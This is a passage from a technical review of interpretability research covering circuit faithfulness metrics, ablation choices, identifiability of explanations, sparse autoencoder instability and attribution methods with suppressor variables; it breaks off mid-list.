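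A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score for their circuit too.

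An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. The middle half of the indirect-object scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### The ablation defines part of the task

Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different claims. Suppose one component of a credit model adds 3 points to every applicant's score. Replacing its activity with an average or with another applicant's value changes nothing, so the component appears unnecessary. Replacing it with zero lowers every score by 3, which makes the component seem essential. Both results are correct, because averaging and resampling detect only components that carry information that differs between applicants, while zeroing also detects those that supply something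 constant.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because a program called Tracr compiled it from written code. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. To do this, one attention head needs the position numbers. The third character is at position 3 in every text, so resampling leaves the position numbers intact, and the connection that carries them can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the activations with zeros destroys this information, so the connection has to stay.

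An earlier comparison of three search algorithms used the circuit for zero ablation as the correct answer, although the algorithms used resample ablation, and they appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit for resample ablation as the correct answer and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

For the indirect-object task, replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages over sentences with other names preserves that prediction, so the test isolates the choice between the two names. But differences in task don't justify every difference in scores. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, even though using more sentences doesn't change the task.

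### Comparing circuits with chance

A score of 87 per cent means little unless we know what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from Tracr models, including the one that counts x's. The other four were the circuit that continues repeated text such as "Dursley", the indirect-object circuit, a circuit that completes a year with a later one ("from the year 1973 to the year 19"), and one that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

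| Test | Requirement | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outperforms the model between 40 and 60 per cent of the time | Both Tracr circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's | Both Tracr circuits, repeated text |
| Minimality | Removing any edge has a larger effect than removing 90 per cent of the edges added at random | Both Tracr circuits, repeated text, Python |

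The indirect-object and later-year circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not.

Passing these tests means only that the data did not contradict the requirement, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. The equivalence test also ignores the size of errors, so it would fail a circuit that always scores slightly below the model but pass one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

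Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, which required a circuit to be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of 100 circuits built from random paths through the model. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges, and the repeated-text and Python circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. So the published circuits are far from arbitrary, even though most fall short of the ideal.

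Tests that remove a circuit were harder to interpret. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it. But for the indirect-object and later-year tasks, replacing the whole model's activity with activity from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This anomaly disappeared when activity was replaced with zeros instead. The anomaly probably arose because replacing everything reproduces an ordinary run on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activity mixes two prompts, which never happens in an ordinary run.

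### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

When every study chooses its own ablation, nobody can tell which search method finds the best circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which dates from 2025, fixes a common procedure. Most search methods give each edge an importance score, so a researcher can produce a circuit of any size by moving the cut-off. The benchmark therefore combines results over all sizes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives its two measures as follows, where Cₖ is the circuit containing a proportion k of the model's edges:

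CPR = ∫₀¹ Faithfulness(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − Faithfulness(Cₖ)| dk

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs the task as well as the full model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the circuit-model difference (CMD) should be low. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size and another's have a faithfulness of exactly 1, the first method has the better CPR (1.2 versus 1) and the second has the better CMD (0 versus 0.2).

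A circuit can score above 1 by omitting components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. This omission improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. CPR is therefore suited to finding the components that perform a task best, but an explanation of the model should be judged by CMD.

A 2025 competition used the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the entries that did particularly well at finding circuits either combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that did best on both measures. The entry combined three methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients with a fourth that learns which edges to remove.

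*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later tested RelP, another gradient-based method, on Llama 3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. The comparison used the benchmark's original results for the other methods, so it doesn't show whether RelP would beat the combined entry.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Such rankings are reliable only if the better of two circuits gets the better faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this without using a search method. They started from published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models and from the known circuits of ten small transformers built for testing interpretability methods. They then swapped k components in each circuit for k from outside it, so that every candidate for a task had the same size. They replaced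 anywhere from a single component to three-quarters of the circuit, and made up to 30 random versions of each edit size. The indirect-object circuit has 963 edges in this format, so a 5 per cent edit swaps 48 of them.

Geng and colleagues gave each candidate circuit a faithfulness score on 100 prompts, based on how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then measured its behaviour on 100 new prompts, usually as the percentage of its answers that agreed with the model's. For this second measurement they always used resampling. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one that behaved worse on the new prompts has the higher faithfulness score.

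The table gives the percentage of candidate pairs that were misranked in the pretrained models. The figures in brackets show how much worse the higher-scoring circuit's behaviour was in those cases, on average, in percentage points:

| Task | Scored with resampling | Scored with averages | Scored with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
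| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

In one of the small transformers, scoring circuits by zero ablation gave the wrong ranking in 72 per cent of comparisons between a candidate circuit and the known one, with an average loss of 61 points.

With resampling, the score usually ranked the better circuit first. When it didn't, the median loss in the pretrained models was one point. Each circuit's behaviour was measured in 300 runs, so one point is about three answers, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a loss of at least five points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

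The results for zero ablation look much worse, partly because of the change of task that Miller and colleagues describe. The faithfulness score tests whether a circuit works without constant information, while the measure of behaviour tests it with that information present, and a circuit may do better on one test than the other. Still, the large losses show that a score based on zero ablation is a poor guide to behaviour under resampling.

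Misranking was more common among circuits from four automated search methods. With resampling, between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs from the same method were misranked on the pretrained models, depending on the method, although the average loss was only one to two points. These circuits were probably harder to rank because most were closer in quality than the edited ones. Changing the metric didn't help. Across all fourteen tasks, the rate for edited circuits under resampling rose from 3.7 per cent with the original score to 5.2 per cent with differences in probability and 6.1 per cent with logit differences.

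Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to "context distortion". The components in a circuit receive signals from those outside it, so replacing the outside signals also changes what the circuit computes. A circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and put back some of the model's original signals, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring the signals into about 5 per cent of the receiving components was enough.

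This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. It would be stronger if we knew how often the same search could turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may perform some of the computation attributed to the circuit.

The study's measure of behaviour has a similar weakness, since it is also an ablation test. This is hard to avoid, because a circuit's behaviour is undefined until someone chooses the values that the rest of the model supplies to it. The study therefore shows that one ablation score can conflict with another measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers, but not which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism.

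### What a passed test allows one to say

In the original test of the indirect-object circuit, the circuit's 26 heads recovered 87 per cent of the model's average logit difference. The test used sentences from 15 templates, replaced the other heads' activity with averages over sentences with three different names, and left the perceptrons running. A claim that omits any of these conditions is broader than the evidence supports.

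The claim doesn't imply that removing the circuit would remove the behaviour. Disabling the name movers to stop the model from choosing the right name would have lowered its logit difference by only 5 per cent. The claim also doesn't rule out other circuits that would score equally well.

Ablation tests also don't establish what each component of a circuit does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit, while explaining the components still depends largely on human analysis. It proposes a benchmark for explaining them.

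Claims about what each component does need separate tests. To check that the name mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. But a component's role in one task may not carry over to another. The heads that continue repeated text also belong to the indirect-object circuit, where they signal where the repeated name first appeared.

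Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of the proposed algorithm. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John, the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4 per cent. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, but not the claim that these particular heads detect it, since a model that used other components to detect it would make the same errors.

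## Can the evidence single out one explanation?

Several different circuits can pass every test researchers apply. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the standards researchers have set. If several candidates meet those standards, more data of the same kind won't help researchers choose between them.

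### Every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a large model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough for a near-complete search. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned the XOR function of the inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

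They searched in both of the ways that researchers usually work. One way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible part of the network on its own, kept the parts that always gave the right answer, and tried to read each neuron in them as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Neither search gave a unique result:

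| Question | Candidates that met the standard perfectly |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network can compute XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the algorithms tested |
| Where in the network are the algorithm's steps? | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

A neuron can be read as more than one logic gate because its activation can take many values, while a gate's output is either on or off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.75. The reading of each later neuron only has to fit the readings of the neurons that feed into it, so the possible readings of the whole network multiply.

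The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had fewer neurons available for each gate.

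These networks are an extreme case because two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers had at most three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about wide layers. Many of the circuits may be near-duplicates, since adding a harmless neuron to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but in these experiments simplicity alone did not single out one explanation.

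### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers rely on causal abstraction to locate an algorithm in a network. By this definition, a network implements an algorithm if their states can be mapped to each other so that interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network.

Suppose we think that a loan network follows the procedure of network A. It first works out S, whether the applicant has at least one of "no default" and collateral, and then approves the applicant if S is true and income is high. The test has five steps:

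1. Choose the neurons that supposedly hold S.
2. Run the network on an applicant with high income, a past default and no collateral. S is false, so the network rejects the applicant.
3. Run it on an applicant with low income, no past default and no collateral. S is true, but the network rejects this applicant too, because of the low income.
4. Run the high-income applicant again, but replace the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity from the low-income applicant's run.
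5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Income is high and S is now true, so the algorithm approves. Check whether the network does the same.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Network A would score 100 per cent, but Network B would fail on this pair of applicants. Both of its checks require high income, so both fail for the low-income applicant, and copying their results into the other run can't produce an approval. The test can therefore distinguish two networks with identical outputs and Shapley values.

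### When the map does the work

Real networks rarely store a quantity like S in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that supposedly hold S, then convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, because many researchers believe networks store information along directions in their activations.

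The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task aligns perfectly with every algorithm for that task. The theorem assumes that one could list the possible inputs, that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some state of each layer leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

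Network B shows why these assumptions matter. If its two checks output exactly 0 or 1, all low-income applicants have the same activations after the checks, and no map can recover S. But in a trained network, the activations usually differ slightly from one applicant to the next. A flexible enough map can use these differences to identify the applicant and compute S itself. After the swap, it can pick an activation that makes the network approve. The alignment is then perfect, even though the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

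The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, but the experiments do. In one task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. With the most flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random parameters. On trained networks, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network carried out the algorithm's steps. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where those steps took place.

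They also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the ones about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, determining whether the giver is the first or second person named. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on models with random parameters, which can't complete the sentences.

In practice, though, not every algorithm fitted every network. For the task with pairs of vectors, one proposed algorithm copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, with all the maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small to align it with the network.

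### Linear maps, new names and complexity

A linear map may miss information that a network stores in some other way, but a flexible map can make a false explanation fit. Sutter and colleagues discuss three responses to this dilemma and don't regard any as a complete solution.

One option is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as it should if they detect something the model has learned. But there is good evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may be learning part of the task themselves.

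Researchers can also require the map to generalise. The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A real intermediate step should work for any name, so this test can expose a map that has memorised its training examples. The test is useful only if maps for networks that follow the algorithm pass it.

The third response is to penalise complex maps. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a complex enough probe can learn a property by itself instead of reading it from the model. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. They never agreed on how much accuracy should justify how much complexity.

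With a null control, researchers don't have to set that penalty. They can train the same kind of map on the trained network and on a random one, and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence. In the experiment on names, this would rule out the flexible maps, which succeed on both networks, and keep the linear ones. But it would not guarantee a unique explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 locations using simple mappings that only sorted activations into 0 and 1.

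### How circuits change with data and settings

An explanation that isn't identifiable stays ambiguous even with unlimited data. Circuits can also vary because researchers find them from limited data with particular settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation for a family of fast search methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients. The experiments used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters each.

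In one study, researchers resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. With newly generated datasets, the overlap was 0.790. Resampling may exaggerate the instability, because each resample contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts, with some repeated.

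Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its average. The fast estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On the task of completing a year with a later one, changing two settings of the same method gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in one of the Llama models. The circuits shared only three connections (a reported overlap of 0.086), yet each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts. The overlap fell to 0.071 on the indirect-object task, but this result is less informative because those circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so none of them was a good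 explanation.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their measure weights all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core but variable outer parts would score low. Certified circuits, described earlier, keep only the components that the search selects consistently.

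### Features that depend on the random seed

SAEs vary between runs even when the data are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

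SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. Training more SAEs slowly increased the proportion of features found in at least one other SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the features that appeared in only one SAE were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The label of its partner in the other SAE described single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

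The amount of variation depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature reappears when the seed changes, training 96 SAEs in their main experiment. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. These are their results for three types trained on GPT-2, each with about 60 features active at a time:

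| Type of SAE | Variation in activations reproduced | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of SAE in this comparison gave the worst reconstruction. With longer training, the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8 per cent. Removing some of the stable features damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, so the unstable features mattered less to the model. Most features were unstable in an SAE trained on a random version of GPT-2, so measuring stability exposed a failure that good scores for automatic labels could hide.

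Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs pointed in different directions but covered largely the same subspace of the activations, so these features are not simply noise. They reproduced this effect with artificial data that had 80 independent features and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but any one feature learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

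This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in real models. In GPT-2, the shared subspace was also large, with about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the activations by the researchers' measure, so knowing that it is reproducible doesn't give an auditor a concept to look for.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way but become active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from an SAE trained with a different seed, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature.

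In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or gave the second SAE random decoder directions, so the successes weren't due to chance. But in the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with similarities above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder failed. That cutoff is close to the standard Paulo and Belrose used for shared features, so their 30 per cent might be lower if they had compared effects. The failure rate may differ in language models.

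Li also found a check that takes less computation. It compares what the two features add at the layer where the SAE operates, and it correctly predicted the result for about 99 per cent of pairs. Li devised this check after seeing the main results, but it also worked on new images and on a new sample of features.

### Which claims need a unique explanation?

These results can support two conclusions. One is that researchers aren't entitled to say they have found the mechanism behind a behaviour, because they haven't ruled out the alternatives. The other is that several descriptions of a network can be true and useful at once. In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues draw a parallel with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics refer to different quantities but make the same predictions.

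The comparison with physics applies only to explanations that agree about every experiment. Two algorithms aligned with the same network may disagree about interventions that nobody has tried. But some apparent conflicts disappear once we state the claims carefully. Each of the 85 XOR circuits can compute XOR on its own, just as {income, no default} and {income, collateral} are each sufficient for the same loan. The OR and AND readings of a neuron both follow from the fuller description that its activation rises with the number of inputs that are 1.

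So the answer depends on the claim:

| Claim | Must the evidence exclude alternatives? |
|---|---|
| These components are enough to produce the behaviour on these inputs | No, because other sets of components may also be enough |
| Changing this feature changes the output in this way | No, an intervention can test it directly |
| This feature detects harmful requests with a known error rate | No, but someone must measure the rate again for a new SAE |
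| The model uses this algorithm and not that one | Yes, at least the rival algorithm |
| Removing this circuit will remove the behaviour | Yes, because another circuit might take over |
| The model has no mechanism for this behaviour | Yes, all of them |

Engineers can test a claim about what removing a circuit would do by disabling the circuit, although the result covers only the inputs they try. No single experiment can test the claim that a mechanism is absent. For example, an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one SAE might have found one in an SAE trained with a different seed.

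### Comparing models without choosing an explanation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two models share an explanation, whatever that explanation is. They call two explanations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Their algorithm creates variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, measuring similarity by how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two models share an explanation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. The score is 0 if each is always closer to its own variant.

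Sun and Toneva tested this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 models of each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. The score can therefore also indicate how closely two algorithms are related.

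On the indirect-object task, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits. If high scores mean that models share an algorithm, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. But models in a family also share training data and a basic design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

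The method still has some identifiability problems. It needs a circuit to start from, so a badly chosen circuit could produce variants that no longer follow the original algorithm. It also relies on linear similarity, so it could miss a shared algorithm that two models encode in non-linearly related ways. But researchers can check its results on models with known algorithms, and they can compare two models without first deciding which of many descriptions is correct.

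## When does explaining a model tell us about the world?

Scientists often explain a model because they want to understand what it predicts. A biologist might train a network to predict which tumours respond to a drug, then use SHAP scores to look for genes that influence the response. For this to work, the network must predict the response well, the scores must match what the network computes, and the response in real tumours must depend on those genes in the way the scores indicate.

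### Accurate predictions and faithful explanations

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even perfectly accurate predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation don't establish how the phenomenon being modeled works. Researchers check accuracy by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces the outcomes.

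One of their examples is a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted some areas unrelated to the disease, including the markers that label the body's left or right side. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps correctly showed that the networks used the markers. But the markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

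Testing a network at new hospitals can't reveal that it relies on a misleading feature if that feature accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose sick patients are always X-rayed in a different position from healthy ones. A network that relies on position would then predict well at every hospital. To detect this reliance, researchers would have to break the link between position and disease, for example by X-raying every patient in the same position.

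In both examples, a faithful explanation would still help, because it would show that the model relied on the markers or the position, which a radiologist knows are not signs of disease. Scientists most want to learn from an explanation when they hope to discover an unknown mechanism, but then they don't have such knowledge to check it against.

The problem remains even if a model is always right and uses only genuine features. Suppose a human loan officer first checks whether an applicant has collateral, no default, or both, and then looks at income. Networks A and B both predict all her decisions, but only A follows the same steps. An accurate explanation of B therefore wouldn't describe how she decides. A researcher who has only one of the networks can't tell from its predictions whether its steps match hers. A more detailed explanation, such as a circuit, would only add information about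 the network.

The argument shows that the inference from model to world is not logically valid, but few scientific inferences are. An explanation could still make a hypothesis more likely if training usually finds the real mechanism. Oh and Jin would answer that evidence for this has to come from outside, such as from models of systems that scientists already understand. That seems right, but we cannot tell from their argument how strong such evidence might be.

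They also consider models with causal knowledge built in, such as a network that can only combine genes along known pathways. They argue that a faithful explanation of this network may describe the real pathways, but only because the researchers who built it put them there. This is slightly overstated, because causal assumptions and data together can reveal facts that neither contains alone, such as which of the permitted pathways has the largest effect.

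Oh and Jin accept explanations as accounts of how a phenomenon might work, if existing theory supports them or someone can test them. They reject only the claim that an explanation by itself shows how the phenomenon actually works.

### A faithful score for an uninformative feature

Even a correct list of the features a model relies on can mislead. A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a physiological marker for a disease. The disease is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between them.

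For example, let y be 1 for a patient who has the disease and −1 for one who doesn't. Let d be the marker's baseline, which is 1 for men and −1 for women. The measured marker is x₁ = y + d, and the patient's file also records sex as x₂ = d. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. It gives sex a weight of −1, equal in size to the marker's weight, although men and women are equally likely to have the disease.

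The table shows the SHAP scores when the four kinds of patient are equally common. The usual version of SHAP treats the features as independent, while conditional SHAP accounts for the relationship between them.

| Patient | Marker | Output | Usual SHAP: marker | Usual SHAP: sex | Conditional SHAP: marker | Conditional SHAP: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the disease | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
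| Man without it | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Woman with the disease | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Woman without it | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the usual version of SHAP, sex gets a score of 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A scientist might wrongly conclude that being female raises the risk of the disease. Ranking the features by the average size of their scores doesn't help, since both features average 1. Conditional SHAP lowers the average for sex to 1/4, but not to zero.

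Yet the usual scores are faithful to the model. Changing the recorded sex while keeping the marker fixed changes the output. The model also needs both features, because a marker of 0 could belong to a woman with the disease or a man without it. With only the marker, the model could be right at most 75 per cent of the time.

The idea of a model "using" a feature is less clear than it seems. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar model whose output is statistically independent of the suppressor. The output here is also independent of the suppressor. If the baseline shifted, the marker and the record would shift together, and the output would stay the same.

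### Which methods give suppressors importance?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in a slightly more general case. One feature is the class (1 or −1) plus noise, and the other is only noise. If the two noises have a correlation of c and standard deviations of s₁ and s₂, the best possible classifier weights the features in the ratio

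1 : −c × s₁/s₂

If the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Looking only at the highest-ranked features therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor when the noises are correlated. Their formula for integrated gradients is wrong, because in a linear model a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline. But the suppressor's correct score is also non-zero unless the suppressor equals its baseline.

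Common tests of faithfulness don't catch the problem either. If an evaluator deletes sex from the medical example, the model can no longer separate women with the disease from men without it. The test would correctly show that sex is important to the model.

A few methods, all of which use the relationships between features in the data, gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. The simplest, called Pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the medical example, this covariance is 1 for the marker and 0 for sex.

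*Scrutinizing XAI* tested more methods on simulated images of 8 × 8 pixels. The two left corners contained a signal that depended on the class, and the two upper corners contained a distracting pattern unrelated to the class. Assigning importance to the right half of an image was therefore always a mistake. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They then measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen pixel with signal above a randomly chosen pixel without it.

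At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME's score stayed near 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern scored close to 1. Some methods gave more importance to the corner that contained only the distraction than to the corner that contained only the signal.

This benchmark favours Pattern because it defines the right answer as the pixels related to the class and uses linear data, but real data are often non-linear. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the idea to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's and converts the weights in a similar way. On a benchmark of non-linear tasks, PatternLocal gave less importance to suppressors than other methods did.

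### Should attributions describe the model or the data?

Haufe and colleagues blame these failures on researchers' usual practice of designing an algorithm first and then demonstrating it on selected examples, without defining what a correct explanation would be. LIME's developers, for instance, never specified which features it should highlight. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and then design a method for that problem. Researchers would analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers before working on improvements such as robustness.

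They offer one formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome the model predicts. They argue that scientific discovery, checking models and choosing interventions all require it.

One possible reply is that this asks attributions to answer a question about the data, when their purpose is to describe the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had already argued that the right choice depends on the use. They compared the two versions of SHAP in two settings:

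- For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to their average values in the order that SHAP ranked them. The usual version lowered the predicted risk much faster. It could hardly have lost, because in a linear model its score is exactly the change that resetting the feature produces.
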